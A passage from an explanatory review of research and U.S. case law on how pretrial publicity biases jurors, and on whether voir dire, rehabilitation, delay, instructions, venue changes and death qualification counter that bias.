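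The articles against Cummings had no such effect on verdicts. Jurors who had read them voted guilty less often after deliberating than before, and ended up close to jurors who had read nothing. Ruva and Coy suggest that discussion reminded people of the standard of proof, since a juror arguing for acquittal can always appeal to reasonable doubt. Deliberation did roughly what courts hope for here, but it doesn't do so reliably. In the University of South Florida Sarasota-Manatee's *Bias by design*, Ruva describes research with 126 jury deliberations in which jurors who had read irrelevant stories took on the bias of those who had read stories against the defendant.

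Even a modest bias could matter once jurors vote together. Locatelli cites the early jury researchers Kalven and Zeisel, who found that the majority at the start of deliberation prevailed in over 90% of trials. If each of twelve jurors independently has a 42% chance of favouring conviction, the jury will begin with a majority for guilt about 20% of the time. Publicity might, on average, raise each juror's chance by 16 points to 58%, which would raise the jury's chance of starting with that majority by 41 points to 61%.

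That calculation assumes that everyone on the jury read the same kind of publicity and that discussion favours neither side. Real juries are usually more mixed, and any shift towards leniency during discussion would help the defendant. Across the studies that Locatelli and colleagues pooled, deliberation did not significantly increase or reduce the effect of publicity. In any case, sealing the jury keeps out new articles but does not stop jurors who remember the old ones from influencing the others.

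### What the experiments cannot show

A mock juror's vote doesn't affect a real defendant, and people might weigh the evidence more carefully if it did. Critics also object to the use of students, though this seems to be a smaller problem than it sounds. Ruva's review cites a meta-analysis of 53 jury simulations, with 17,716 participants, which found that students and others did not differ significantly in how often they convicted. Steblay and colleagues found larger publicity effects among non-students.

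The short trial is more worrying. Ruva and Coy's participants read six articles and then heard about fifteen minutes of actual testimony, whereas a real jury may listen to witnesses for weeks. Deliberation was also short. According to Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, between two and four juries failed to reach a verdict in four of the six groups, and longer discussion would probably have produced fewer deadlocks. Half of each mixed jury had read the same slanted articles, so we can infer little about a real jury on which one or two people remember a headline.

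The measured effect of publicity also depends on the comparison group. People who have read a neutral report of the same crime already know something about the case, while people who have read unrelated news do not, so the same article can look more or less damaging depending on which group researchers compare its readers with. Publicity is also only one kind of earlier influence. *Juror characteristics on trial*, a mock-trial study of rape within a relationship, found that beliefs people held before the trial predicted their verdicts both before and after deliberation.

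Sceptics' best argument comes from the records of real trials. Jon Bruschke, a communications scholar, thinks researchers have greatly overstated the effect of pretrial publicity. Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury’s Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity* summarises a 1999 study of federal murder trials in which he found the same conviction rate in cases with heavy publicity as in cases with none, and the highest rate in cases with a little. His co-author, Loges, told Oregon State University that a later study of more than 800 murder and bank robbery cases also found no link between the amount of coverage and how likely a guilty verdict was.

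Those studies counted coverage but did not assess the strength of the evidence in each case, which Loges said would have cost too much. Heavily covered defendants may have had better lawyers or weaker cases against them, and either could hide an effect of publicity. In a 2009 study of Indiana trials, which Locatelli describes, judges and lawyers rated the evidence. Publicity was still related to verdicts after the researchers controlled for those ratings. When they split the trials by strength of evidence, however, the relation was significant only where the evidence was moderately strong. This matches the pattern in the laboratory and suggests that publicity matters most in cases that could go either way.

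The long delay before trial is the hardest condition for experiments to reproduce. Bruschke points out that six months to two years often pass between a defendant's first court appearance and the trial, while the experiments usually allow a few weeks at most. He cites a study in which people read three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer seventeen times. Two weeks later, only one reader could recall the name. But a juror can forget a name and still have the impression that the man is dangerous, just as some voters keep a judgment of a candidate after forgetting the advertisement behind it. Experiments with a gap of one or two weeks can't measure how much of that impression would remain after a year.

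## Experiments on questioning, delay and instructions as remedies

Psychologists have used mock jurors to test questioning, postponement and instructions, the remedies that courts add to isolation. Kerr's *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors* (1994) reviewed the early research on these remedies and on whether jurors correct one another during deliberation. With few exceptions, the research cast doubt on every remedy.

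A remedy can change verdicts without undoing the effect of publicity. Suppose 60% of mock jurors who read damaging articles convict, compared with 40% of those who read unrelated news. If a judge's warning lowers these figures to 50% and 30%, jurors have become more lenient, but publicity still adds 20 percentage points. If the warning lowers only the first figure, to 40%, it has removed the effect of publicity. Defendants with bad press benefit in both cases, but in the first they are still more likely to be convicted than other defendants, and some guilty people who received no press coverage also go free.

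### Asking jurors whether they can be fair

When a potential juror admits to an opinion about a case, an American judge usually asks whether the juror can set it aside and be fair. Some lawyers call this "the magic question", because a juror who says yes will probably survive a challenge for cause. Robertson, Yokum and Palmer's *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias* summarises experiments, published in full in 2019, that tested whether the answer is reliable.

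The researchers gave half of their mock jurors an article that portrayed a defendant very negatively and would have been inadmissible in court. The other half read an irrelevant article. Everyone then answered questions about their own impartiality, drawn from Supreme Court guidance, and watched a 32-minute video of a medical malpractice trial with opening and closing statements, two expert witnesses and a judge's instructions. Each person decided alone whether the plaintiff had proved negligence and, if so, how much to award for pain and suffering. The researchers then removed from the data everyone who had admitted possible bias, as a court might have done, and checked whether the article still affected the judgments of those who remained.

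The damaging article led to more verdicts against the defendant and higher damages. Among the jurors who passed the screening, those who had read it still awarded far more than those who had read the irrelevant article. Most participants denied any bias. Those who had read the damaging article were no more likely to admit bias than the others, and participants who admitted it were no more likely to find the defendant negligent than those who denied it.

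Screening on an answer like this shrinks the jury pool without lowering the share of people who are biased. Suppose publicity has changed how 16 people in a pool of 100 would vote, and 25 of the 100 admit to doubts about their fairness. If admitting doubts is unrelated to having been influenced, a judge who dismisses those 25 will on average remove 4 of the 16 and 21 of the others. That leaves 12 influenced people among 75, which is still 16%.

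Robertson and Yokum co-founded a company that sells research to litigants, so they have some interest in showing that courts need better methods. They acknowledge that people in a real courthouse might judge themselves more accurately, or might feel more pressure to sound fair. But an older experiment, in which experienced professionals did the screening, produced much the same result.

Kerr, Kramer and colleagues (1991), in *On the Effectiveness of Voir Dire in Criminal Cases*, asked trial judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers to assess mock jurors on videotape. The researchers first excluded only jurors who admitted they might find it difficult to disregard the publicity. The publicity still affected the remaining jurors, and the excluded jurors were no more likely to convict than the rest. The researchers then applied all the challenges the professionals would have made, including peremptory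 challenges, which lawyers may use a limited number of times without giving a reason. The remaining jurors still decided differently from people who had never seen the publicity.

Kerr and colleagues found that challenged jurors were no more biased than unchallenged ones, so the lawyers do not seem to have spotted the bias. Even if lawyers were good at spotting it, the two sides' peremptory challenges might cancel out, because the prosecution and the defence want to remove opposite kinds of juror.

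Extended questioning could also work by making jurors think about their biases and correct them. In 1992, Dexter, Cutler and Moran tested this with 68 students, some of whom had read damaging publicity before they watched a trial. The students went through either minimal or extended questioning. Extended questioning lowered ratings of the defendant's guilt overall, but it did not significantly reduce the difference between students who had read the publicity and those who had not. *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases* (Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues, 2002) counts this experiment among the evidence that voir dire does little against publicity. But with only about 17 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could have missed a useful reduction in the publicity's effect.

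### Why people misjudge their own bias

According to Robertson and colleagues, to remove an unwanted influence a juror must notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust by the right amount. People answering the magic question have to predict, before they have heard any evidence, whether they will manage all this.

Jurors have trouble noticing the influence, because when they distort testimony to fit an earlier leaning, they experience this simply as a reaction to the witness. Those who do notice it may not want to correct it. A juror who knows that the defendant confessed may see no reason to ignore the confession just because a judge has excluded it. Jurors who do try to correct themselves cannot know what they would have thought without the article, so they may correct too little or too much.

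People are better at seeing bias in others than in themselves. *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, a review of research on this asymmetry, attributes it partly to self-esteem and partly to differences in how people perceive themselves and others. It begins in childhood and appears across cultures. Robertson and colleagues therefore asked mock jurors whether *other* jurors who had read the same article could be impartial. Many said that others would be biased, while insisting that they themselves would not. But people who had read the irrelevant article also suspected others more than themselves, so dismissing everyone who doubted other people's fairness might leave too few jurors. The researchers also could not confirm that the new question identified biased jurors any better.

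Some jurors may know that they are biased and say otherwise. Mykol Hamilton, a psychologist who advises lawyers on jury selection, studied the 2010 murder case against Stephen Hall, a Kentucky doctor. In a telephone survey of 400 residents, 57% said they believed Hall was guilty. Of the 44 potential jurors whom the court questioned individually, only 22%, about ten people, said so, although 91% of each group had heard about the case. In The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, Hamilton blames the way judges and lawyers asked their questions. She and her colleagues examined 604 interviews from eleven high-profile cases and found that all eleven judges had stressed the duty to be fair, or otherwise signalled the expected answer, before jurors could admit bias. Hamilton ran the Hall survey for the defence and the court sample was small, but the gap is large.

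Who asks the questions may also affect the answers. JD Supra's *Avoid Social Desirability Bias* cites a 1987 study in which potential jurors shifted their answers towards what was expected more when a judge questioned them than when a lawyer did.

Hamilton and Kate Zephyrhawke then tested the wording itself in a survey about another Kentucky murder case, reported in The Jury Expert's *Part I* (2015). The 311 respondents, who all knew of the case, each rated one randomly chosen version of two statements. The share expressing doubt that they could put aside their opinions was 21% when the first statement used the words "would be able to put aside", compared with 52% when it used "might have some trouble". Only 4% expressed doubt about presuming the defendant "innocent until proven guilty beyond a reasonable doubt", but 22% to 30% did when the researchers replaced that familiar phrase with "not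 guilty", asked about difficulty instead of ability, or did both.

Hamilton and Zephyrhawke treat the higher figures as reflecting more honest answers, and conclude that traditional wording may lead nearly a third of potential jurors to hide their difficulty in putting opinions aside. That conclusion is probably too strong, because people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and agreeing meant confidence in one version but doubt in the other. The survey also did not follow anyone to a verdict. If admissions are as uninformative as Kerr and colleagues found, using a question that produces more of them will mainly lead courts to dismiss more potential jurors.

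Not every judge asks leading questions about fairness. In *Asking about bias*, Clayman and Fox (2025) analysed 107 questions from five routine American trials and found that judges and lawyers asked about possible bias almost three times as often as they asked about fairness. They usually softened the question, for instance by asking whether "anything" about a past experience might affect the juror's ability to serve. This wording makes it less embarrassing for jurors to admit a problem, but it may also suggest that the questioner does not expect one.

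Judges also err by treating a confident answer as a sign of fairness. *Judging Bias* (2008) used invented descriptions of six potential jurors with obvious reasons to be biased, such as, in a drunk-driving case, a man whose niece had been killed by a drunk driver. Each juror promised to be fair, either firmly or with a hedge such as "I would try". In the first experiment, public defenders expected a judge to dismiss an average of 3.7 of the six jurors if they hedged and 3.0 if they sounded firm. Prosecutors expected a smaller difference in the same direction.

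The researchers then put the same cases to 77 trial judges. The judges also expected more dismissals after hedged answers, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the six cases taken together. In half of the cases, they personally rated the confident juror as more likely to be fair. When people waiting for jury service read the same descriptions, the juror's confidence made no difference to them. Judges may have practical reasons to rely on a juror's confidence, since an appeal court will read the transcript and it is awkward to tell a citizen who has just promised to be fair that the court does not believe them.

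### Asking doubtful jurors to promise

If a potential juror admits bias, the judge often tries what lawyers call rehabilitation. The judge explains a juror's duty and asks whether the person can put the bias aside. Someone who says yes may then serve.

Crocker and Kovera (2010), in *The Effects of Rehabilitative Voir Dire on Juror Bias and Decision Making*, compared rehabilitative questioning with standard questioning before jurors watched a video of an insanity-defence trial. Rehabilitation lowered ratings of guilt and changed how jurors saw the defendant's mental state. But it affected biased and unbiased jurors in much the same way, so it did not correct the bias as intended. In a second experiment, watching a judge rehabilitate jurors did not change what people thought the judge believed about the case, so the leniency probably did not come from jurors inferring which verdict the judge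 thought was right.

Crocker looked further into the causes in a dissertation, *An investigation of the psychological processes involved in juror rehabilitation* (2010). The first study varied the strength of the evidence. Rehabilitative instructions again reduced guilty verdicts among biased and unbiased participants, but did not make jurors better at distinguishing a strong case from a weak one.

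The second study used pretrial publicity. Some participants were asked to suppress what they had read, others were asked to concentrate on the evidence, and a third group received no rehabilitation. People who had read the publicity saw the defendant as guiltier than people who had not, both without rehabilitation and when asked to concentrate on the evidence. When asked to suppress the publicity, they saw the defendant as less guilty than people who had not read it. They had overcorrected, as one might expect of people who want to be fair but cannot tell how much the publicity has influenced them. A court cannot count on the correction matching the bias, because it does not know the size of either.

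Gordon, in *Improving the Accuracy of Juror Self-Reports of Bias*, found that reducing the pressure on jurors to conform did not make them report their bias more accurately. Participants overwhelmingly said they could be impartial even after reading publicity, but their verdicts still showed its effect. Better-worded questions may lead more people to admit bias, as in Hamilton and Zephyrhawke's survey, but Gordon's result suggests that many sincerely believe they can be impartial, so a gentler judge would not get them to admit otherwise.

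Rehabilitation may make this false confidence worse. Salerno, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*, found that mock jurors reported less bias after a judge had rehabilitated them, but their existing attitudes influenced their decisions as much as before. A judge who relies on jurors' own reports of bias would therefore think the rehabilitation had worked.

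### Asking about attitudes instead

The same experiments by Salerno and colleagues provide the best evidence for extended questioning. They recruited 2,041 people online and gave each person one of three civil cases, about an insurer's bad faith, a wrongful birth or a missed medical diagnosis. Beforehand, some participants answered no questions, some answered a minimal set about their legal experience and whether they considered themselves biased, and some answered an extended set about specific attitudes to lawsuits, the kinds of parties involved and the relevant law. Neither the minimal questions nor demographic information predicted how people decided the case. Most of the extended questions predicted both verdicts and damages.

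This works because people can report an opinion without knowing how it will affect their judgment. Someone may truthfully say that most people who sue doctors are greedy, and also sincerely promise to treat a patient's claim fairly. The lawyer can use the stated opinion and ignore the promise.

Even a moderately good question would improve on the magic question. In the earlier pool of 100 people, publicity has influenced 16. Suppose a question flags half of those 16 but also a fifth of the other 84. Dismissing everyone flagged would remove about 25 people, as before, but the influenced share of those who remain would fall from 16% to about 11%.

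However, Salerno and colleagues studied long-held attitudes, not the effect of recent news. A person who has read three articles about a defendant may have ordinary views on crime and the police. Detailed questions about what someone has read and now thinks of the defendant might work as well, but these experiments did not test them. Judges must also be willing to act on the answers. A juror who dislikes lawsuits but promises to be fair will often survive a challenge for cause, and the lawyer must then use one of a limited number of peremptory challenges to remove that juror.

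Courts can use written questionnaires to collect such information. Judicature, a journal about the courts, quotes a court that expected a questionnaire to produce "honest and forthcoming responses" in a trial with heavy media attention. Robertson and colleagues suggest a simpler rule of dismissing anyone who saw the prejudicial report, without asking about fairness. This avoids asking people to judge their own bias, but it works only if enough people missed the news. Dismissing everyone who had heard of the Hall case would have left about one person in eleven.

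### Postponing the trial

A continuance is supposed to work by giving jurors time to forget publicity. In 1990, Kramer, Kerr and Carroll compared factual publicity, which contained incriminating information about a defendant, with emotional publicity, which contained no evidence of guilt but was likely to turn people against the defendant. According to The Jury Expert (2014), the influence of the factual publicity decreased over time, but the influence of the emotional publicity seemed to persist.

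The result is awkward for courts because it suggests that delay works best on publicity about specific facts, such as a previous conviction. Courts can already ask about or rebut those facts more easily than they can a general dislike of the defendant.

The rest of the evidence on delay is thin. The same article cites a 1986 experiment by Davis, who found that publicity had no less effect when people read it a week before the trial than when they read it immediately before. One week is too short to distinguish between rates of fading that would lead a judge to opposite decisions about postponing the trial. If 95% of an influence survived each week, an ordinary experiment would be unlikely to detect the 5% loss, yet a six-month postponement would remove about 74% of the influence. If 99% survived each week, six months would remove only 23%.

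Steblay and colleagues found larger effects after longer intervals, perhaps partly because coverage continued. This is also a problem for a continuance, because newspapers can keep writing about the case during the delay.

### Instructions and educational videos

Telling jurors to disregard publicity appeals to courts because it costs almost nothing. In experiments published in 1974 and 1990, such instructions did not help when the judge gave them at the end of the trial. Bornstein and colleagues thought this might be because jurors would already have interpreted the evidence by then.

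In one experiment, 202 students read a one-page summary of a lawsuit by a woman with ovarian cancer against a chemical company. Half had first read an article reporting that other women with the disease had sued the company and that it had tried to hide its pollution. After reading the summary, some students heard an instruction to ignore pretrial publicity. Others heard it both before and after the summary, and the rest did not hear it.

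Of the students who had read the damaging article, 79% found the company liable, compared with 53% of those who had read a neutral one. Hearing the instruction both before and after the evidence seemed to make students more lenient. Of those students, 55% found the company liable, against 69% of those who heard it only afterwards and 74% of those who never heard it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. But the instruction did not significantly change the gap between readers of the two articles and, as with rehabilitation, appears to have shifted verdicts in both groups.

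Bornstein and colleagues point out that this leniency may be an advantage, because the plaintiff has to prove the case and an early reminder may make jurors take that more seriously. Their experiment was also too small to rule out that instructions have the intended effect. With about 34 students in each of the six groups, an instruction would have had to narrow the gap by roughly 30 percentage points to produce a clearly significant result, and the whole gap was only 26. The case against instructions depends on several experiments having failed to find that effect.

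Judges may also be unable to disregard prejudicial material, despite their legal training. Bornstein and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Landsman and Rakos gave judges and potential jurors a product liability case. Both groups found the defendant liable more often after seeing prejudicial material, even when they were instructed to disregard it.

The federal court for the Western District of Washington made a video to teach jurors about unconscious bias, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Trial by Tabloid*, tested whether it would also protect against publicity. They assigned 330 students to read either publicity or unrelated articles. About nine days later, some students watched the video, and then all of them watched a murder trial. Those who had read the publicity were more likely to convict and found the defendant less credible, and the video did not reduce this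 bias. The video was not designed to counter publicity, and Jones and colleagues think a more specific lesson might work better.

Specific instructions can at least change verdicts in the intended direction. *Can You Reliably Ask Jurors Not to Be Biased*, an article by the law firm Holland & Hart, reports a 2025 experiment in which instructions about implicit bias increased verdicts for Black plaintiffs, while educational videos had no detectable effect. But more verdicts for Black plaintiffs do not by themselves show that jurors judged the evidence more accurately, just as fewer convictions do not show that jurors have set publicity aside.

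Letting jurors hear the other side may reduce bias more than asking them to forget what they have read. Ruva, Dickman and Mayes, in *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, found that exposure to stories both for and against the defendant reduced or eliminated mock jurors' bias, although the order of the stories has mattered in related experiments. A court cannot order a newspaper to print the other side. The defence can answer a damaging report at trial, but if the judge has excluded the information in it, answering it means telling the whole jury something that some members may never have read.

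## Evidence from real jury selection

American courts rely on questioning prospective jurors to remove bias in nearly every publicised case, although experiments give little support to the idea that it works. This is partly because psychologists count any effect of publicity on verdicts as a failure, whereas judges consider only whether each juror can decide on the evidence. Records of real jury selection show how judges apply that test and how many people they dismiss.

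### What a juror may know

The modern test, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), allows a juror to have an opinion on the case as long as he can "lay aside his impression or opinion" and judge the evidence presented in court. The justices thought a stricter rule would be unworkable, because an important case interests almost everyone nearby, including the people best qualified to serve. They drew on the distinction Chief Justice John Marshall made between light and deep impressions in Aaron Burr's 1807 trial.

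Leslie Irvin's own trial failed the test. The prosecutor and police had announced that he had confessed to six murders. Newspapers that reached about 95% of homes in the county reported his past convictions and his offer to plead guilty in return for a 99-year sentence. A reporter asked people in the street what punishment he deserved, and local stations broadcast their answers.

Jury selection took about four weeks. The judge dismissed 268 of 430 people (62%) for fixed opinions and another 103 because they objected to the death penalty. Almost 90% of those asked had some opinion about Irvin's guilt, ranging from suspicion to certainty. Eight of the seated jurors thought he was guilty but promised to be impartial. The Supreme Court accepted that they were sincere but gave their promises little weight. It reasoned that an opinion once formed is "so persistent that it unconsciously fights detachment".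 Psychologists later reached much the same view from experiments.

The number of people dismissed can also help a court decide whether to believe the remaining jurors when they say they are impartial. In *Murphy v. Florida* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the robbery conviction of Jack Murphy, who was famous for stealing a sapphire from a New York museum and had since been convicted of murder. Every juror knew something about his past crimes, but the judge had dismissed only 20 of the 78 people questioned (26%) for prejudging him. The Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that where most people admit to prejudice, the others are more likely to share it without realising.

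A made-up example shows why this makes sense. Suppose half of all biased people admit their bias and no unbiased person claims to be biased. If 80 people in a pool of 100 are biased, 40 of them leave and 40 stay alongside the 20 unbiased people, so two thirds of the remaining pool is biased. If only 20 are biased, 10 leave and 10 stay alongside 80 unbiased people, so the biased share is one ninth. The same questions produce a much more biased jury in a hostile town. Admissions might still indicate how hostile a town is even if, as the experiments suggest, they are a poor guide to which individuals are biased.

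### Whether judges must ask what jurors have read

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991) allows a judge to ask potential jurors whether they have heard about a case without asking what they heard. Dawud Mu'Min was serving a sentence for murder when he slipped away from a work crew and killed a shop owner. Local newspapers reported that he had confessed, described the earlier murder and noted that he had been refused parole six times. Of 26 potential jurors, 16 had heard about the case. The judge asked whether they had formed an opinion and could be impartial, but refused to ask what they had read. Eight of the twelve jurors who convicted Mu'Min had heard something about the case.

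By five votes to four, the justices held that the Constitution does not require questions about the content of news coverage unless a trial would be fundamentally unfair without them. The majority conceded that asking had "a certain commonsense appeal". But it noted that the trial judge was questioning people in groups of four, so one person's account of the news would have informed the other three. Written answers would avoid that problem but would not show the judge how a person behaved when answering. The judge would also still have to decide whether to believe a juror who claimed to have no opinion, however many questions he asked.

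Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that the judge already knew the worst that any juror could have read, because the defence had given him 47 newspaper articles. But he could not learn from them which jurors had read about the confession and which had heard only that someone had been killed. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that a court cannot realistically assess jurors' impartiality without first finding out what they have learned.

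The disagreement over questions is also about who should serve. Under the standards of the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national association of lawyers, a person who remembered highly significant or incriminating information that might be inadmissible could be removed even if they said they could be fair. The answer to a content question could therefore be enough to disqualify someone under the ABA standards but not under the constitutional test, so a judge applying that test has less reason to ask.

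The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the issue in *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022), the case of the Boston Marathon bomber Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. The trial court used a questionnaire to narrow 1,373 prospective jurors to 256, then spent three weeks questioning them. The questionnaire asked which news sources people followed and whether the coverage had led them to form an opinion. The judge removed a question asking them to list the facts they had learned, because he expected it to produce "unmanageable data" and thought it focused too much on knowledge and too little on bias. He did let defence lawyers ask some individuals what they had seen.

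The federal appeals court in Boston, the First Circuit, overturned Tsarnaev's death sentences in 2020, partly because its own 1968 precedent required judges in high-profile cases to ask prospective jurors about the content of the publicity they had seen. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and left the choice of questions to trial judges. The vote was six to three, but the dissenters did not address the publicity question, according to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General. They would have ruled for Tsarnaev on other grounds.

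According to the ABA Journal's *ABA brief backs 'individualized content questioning' of possible jurors in high-publicity cases*, the association told the justices that there was "no adequate substitute" for asking each prospective juror what they had read or heard. It argued that the judge should decide whether jurors have an open mind, because jurors can misjudge their own fairness. The ABA took no position on whether Tsarnaev's sentence should stand. Shanmugam, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Brief for Retired Federal Judges and Former Federal Prosecutors as Amici Curiae*, supported Tsarnaev and pointed out that trial courts had asked such questions in high-profile cases for decades. If so, the answers are unlikely to be as unmanageable as the Boston judge feared.

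Even a direct question can fail if people answer it wrongly. Tsarnaev's lawyers found social media posts that appeared to contradict what two of the seated jurors had told the court. One juror had said she had not commented on the bombing online, but she had shared a post calling Tsarnaev a "piece of garbage". In *US v. Tsarnaev* (2024), the First Circuit sent the case back for an investigation of the two jurors. Lawyers can at least try to check an answer about past behaviour against a record, which they cannot do with a promise to be fair.

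### When courts presume prejudice

A court will sometimes presume that publicity has made a fair trial impossible, whatever the jurors say. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skilling v. United States* (2010) reserves this presumption for "the extreme case". Jeffrey Skilling had run Enron, a Houston energy company whose bankruptcy in 2001 eliminated thousands of local jobs. People in the city were angry enough that the local paper's pet-of-the-week feature reportedly said the animal had enjoyed seeing "those Enron jerks being led away in handcuffs".

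The trial court mailed a 77-question questionnaire to 400 people, and nearly all of them replied. It excused about 90 for hardship. The two sides then agreed to excuse another 119 for bias, hardship or disability, including everyone who said an existing opinion would prevent them from being impartial. The judge questioned others one at a time and by the end of the day had 38 qualified people, from whom the lawyers chose twelve jurors and four alternates.

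The justices gave several reasons for trusting the result. Houston was a large and varied city, the news coverage had included nothing as damaging as a confession, and more than four years had passed since the bankruptcy. The jury had also acquitted Skilling on nine counts, though it convicted him on nineteen. In assessing the questioning, the justices relied on the detailed questionnaire and on the judge's opportunity to watch each person answer. Appeal courts see only a transcript, so they overturn a judge's finding that a juror is impartial only for "manifest error".

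Houston's size is limited evidence that Skilling's jury was impartial. Even if only one resident in ten could judge him fairly, a million adults would include 100,000 suitable jurors, but the court would still have to pick them out from the other 900,000, using much the same questions and promises that failed in the experiments. The acquittals are better evidence, because jurors who simply wanted to punish Skilling would probably have convicted him of everything. But they don't show whether a jury that had never heard of Enron would have convicted him on all nineteen other counts.

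The Skilling questionnaire also casts doubt on the later decision in Boston. The Houston judge preferred the defence's open-ended questions to the government's tick-boxes because he expected more informative answers. He then asked people individually which Enron stories stood out in their minds. This was easier with 400 people than with 1,373, but a judge could do the same after a first round of questionnaires had reduced the pool.

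| Case | People called or questioned | Known reasons for dismissal | Supreme Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Irvin* | 430 | 268 for fixed opinions, 103 for objections to execution | Conviction overturned |
| *Murphy* | 78 | 20 for prejudging the defendant | Conviction upheld |
| *Mu'Min* | 26 questioned as a group | Few for opinions about the case | Conviction upheld |
| *Skilling* | 400 | About 90 for hardship, 119 more for mixed reasons | Jury selection upheld |
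| *Tsarnaev* | 1,373 | 1,117 after the questionnaire, for mixed reasons | Death sentence restored |

A high dismissal rate can result from a hostile community, a strict judge or a long trial that few people could attend, so these figures are hard to compare. They also come from cases that reached the Supreme Court, which are not typical.

Courts do not presume prejudice just because much of the public has seen something damaging. In *Rideau*, the justices presumed it because local television had shown the defendant's confession. Moretto's *Presumed Guilty*, a law student's article on the Boston trial, gives audiences of 24,000, 53,000 and 20,000 for the three broadcasts, in a parish of 150,000 people. At least a third of the residents had therefore not seen the confession. The trial court could have looked for jurors among them, yet three jurors had watched it. Moretto argues that the doctrine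 has since become so demanding and inconsistent that it leaves many defendants without real protection.

The 2025 trial of the music producer Sean Combs in New York involved footage that far more people had seen. A year earlier, CNN had published hotel security video of Combs beating his then girlfriend, the singer Cassie Ventura. The judge dismissed some potential jurors who knew about the video, kept others who said they could still be fair, and did not sequester the jury. In July 2025 the jurors acquitted Combs of racketeering and sex trafficking and convicted him on two less serious counts of transporting people for prostitution. As with Skilling, the mixed verdict suggests that they did not simply punish a man they disliked. Prosecutors also showed the video in court, so all the jurors saw it, and earlier viewing was probably less damaging than it would have been if the judge had excluded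 the video.

### Moving a trial when everyone has seen the news

Combs's lawyers could hardly have escaped the video by moving the trial to another city. Hardaway and Tumminello argued in *Pretrial Publicity in Criminal Cases of National Notoriety* (1996) that a change of venue, normally the most effective remedy for publicity, fails when coverage saturates the whole country. They were referring to sordid tabloid stories, especially shocking crimes, and cases with a famous defendant or victim. Cable television had already made such cases common, and the internet has since made it even easier for local news to spread.

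Moving a trial can still reduce the number of potential jurors with a personal connection to the crime. In 1996 a judge moved the trial over the Oklahoma City bombing, which had killed 168 people, to Denver. People in Colorado had seen the same news, but far fewer of them had lost a friend or relative. Tsarnaev's lawyers asked four times for a trial outside Massachusetts, and the court refused each time. According to Moretto, an extraordinarily high number of people in the jury pool had attended the marathon or run in it, or knew someone who had. A jury pool in another city would have included fewer such people, even if they had seen the same television coverage.

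When moving a trial would not help, a court can at least question potential jurors more thoroughly. Hardaway and Tumminello describe how the court prepared to try the car maker John DeLorean on drug charges. All parties agreed that publicity threatened a fair trial. The judge postponed the trial, called eight groups of 35 potential jurors, gave them a questionnaire about their exposure to the news and allowed each side extra peremptory challenges. The lawyers then questioned people individually about what they had seen and what they now thought. The jury acquitted DeLorean in 1984, but we can't tell how much the extra screening contributed because there was no second jury, chosen in the ordinary way, to compare it with.

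### Mark Twain's complaint

Stricter screening has its own drawback, because people who have heard nothing about a famous case are not a random sample of the public. In *Roughing It* (1872), his comic memoir of the American West, Mark Twain complained that the jury system put "a premium upon ignorance, stupidity and perjury". He described a Nevada murder trial at which the court turned away a minister, a merchant, a mining superintendent and the owner of a quartz mill because they had read or heard about the killing, though each had said that sworn testimony could change his mind. The jury chosen included two ranchmen who could not read and a man who thought incest and arson were the same thing, and it acquitted the defendant.

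He was writing satire, so the details may not be accurate. But the men he wanted on the jury would probably pass today's test, since each promised to decide on the evidence despite having an opinion. The Supreme Court shared his concern in *Irvin*, where it refused to require that jurors know nothing about the case.

The pressure he described still exists. In *Skilling*, the Supreme Court counted it in the trial court's favour that the jurors were "largely uninterested in publicity about Enron". Such jurors may have been less prejudiced, but people who ignored the collapse of one of the city's largest employers may also be less used to following business news, which would be a handicap in a four-month fraud trial. The ABA's stricter rule would lead courts to remove more people who follow the news. That may be justified when the news includes an inadmissible confession, but much less so when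 it only reports an arrest.

### When courts screen for values

Publicity usually concerns one defendant, so a court can look for jurors who missed it. But nearly every adult has moral views about punishment, usually formed long before the crime. American courts still screen for these views in death penalty cases through death qualification, which removes potential jurors whose views on execution would prevent them from following the law.

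Courts once removed opponents of the death penalty from juries far more freely. Illinois law allowed the dismissal of anyone with conscientious scruples against the death penalty, and prosecutors in William Witherspoon's murder trial used it to eliminate nearly half the jury pool. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned his death sentence but not his conviction. It ruled that a general objection to execution was not enough to exclude potential jurors. They could be excluded for their views only if they made it unmistakably clear that they would always vote against death, or that their views would prevent them from judging guilt impartially.

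*Wainwright v. Witt* (1985) relaxed this rule. A judge may now remove a person whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" the performance of a juror's duties, even if the person has not said so with unmistakable clarity. Courts also remove people who would impose death automatically. At Mu'Min's trial, the judge dismissed one potential juror who could not impose the death penalty and another who would consider no lesser sentence for capital murder.

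Death qualification is controversial because the same jury normally decides both guilt and punishment. Someone who could never vote for execution may still be able to decide whether the defendant fired the gun, but is excluded from both decisions. If opponents of execution also tend to be more sceptical of the police or more worried about convicting the innocent, removing them will leave a jury that leans towards conviction before it has heard any evidence.

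Robert Fitzgerald and Phoebe Ellsworth tested part of this argument in *Due Process vs. Crime Control* (1984), a survey of 811 eligible jurors in Alameda County, California. Of the 717 who said they could decide guilt fairly in a capital case, 17.2% said they could never vote for death, so a court could have removed them under *Witherspoon*. These removals would have excluded about a quarter of Black respondents but a sixth of white ones, and 21% of women but 13% of men. Those who remained were more inclined to favour prosecutors, distrust defendants and put crime control ahead of protection for the accused.

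In a companion study, Claudia Cowan, William Thompson and Ellsworth showed 288 adults a two-and-a-half-hour film of a homicide trial. Before any discussion, 77.9% of the people who would have passed death qualification voted to convict, compared with 53.3% of those a court would have excluded. But the excluded group had only 30 people, so the true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from about 6 to 43 percentage points. The researchers also put excluded people on some juries and not on others. Members of the mixed juries remembered the evidence better and were more critical of the witnesses, so removing a minority may also affect the quality of discussion.

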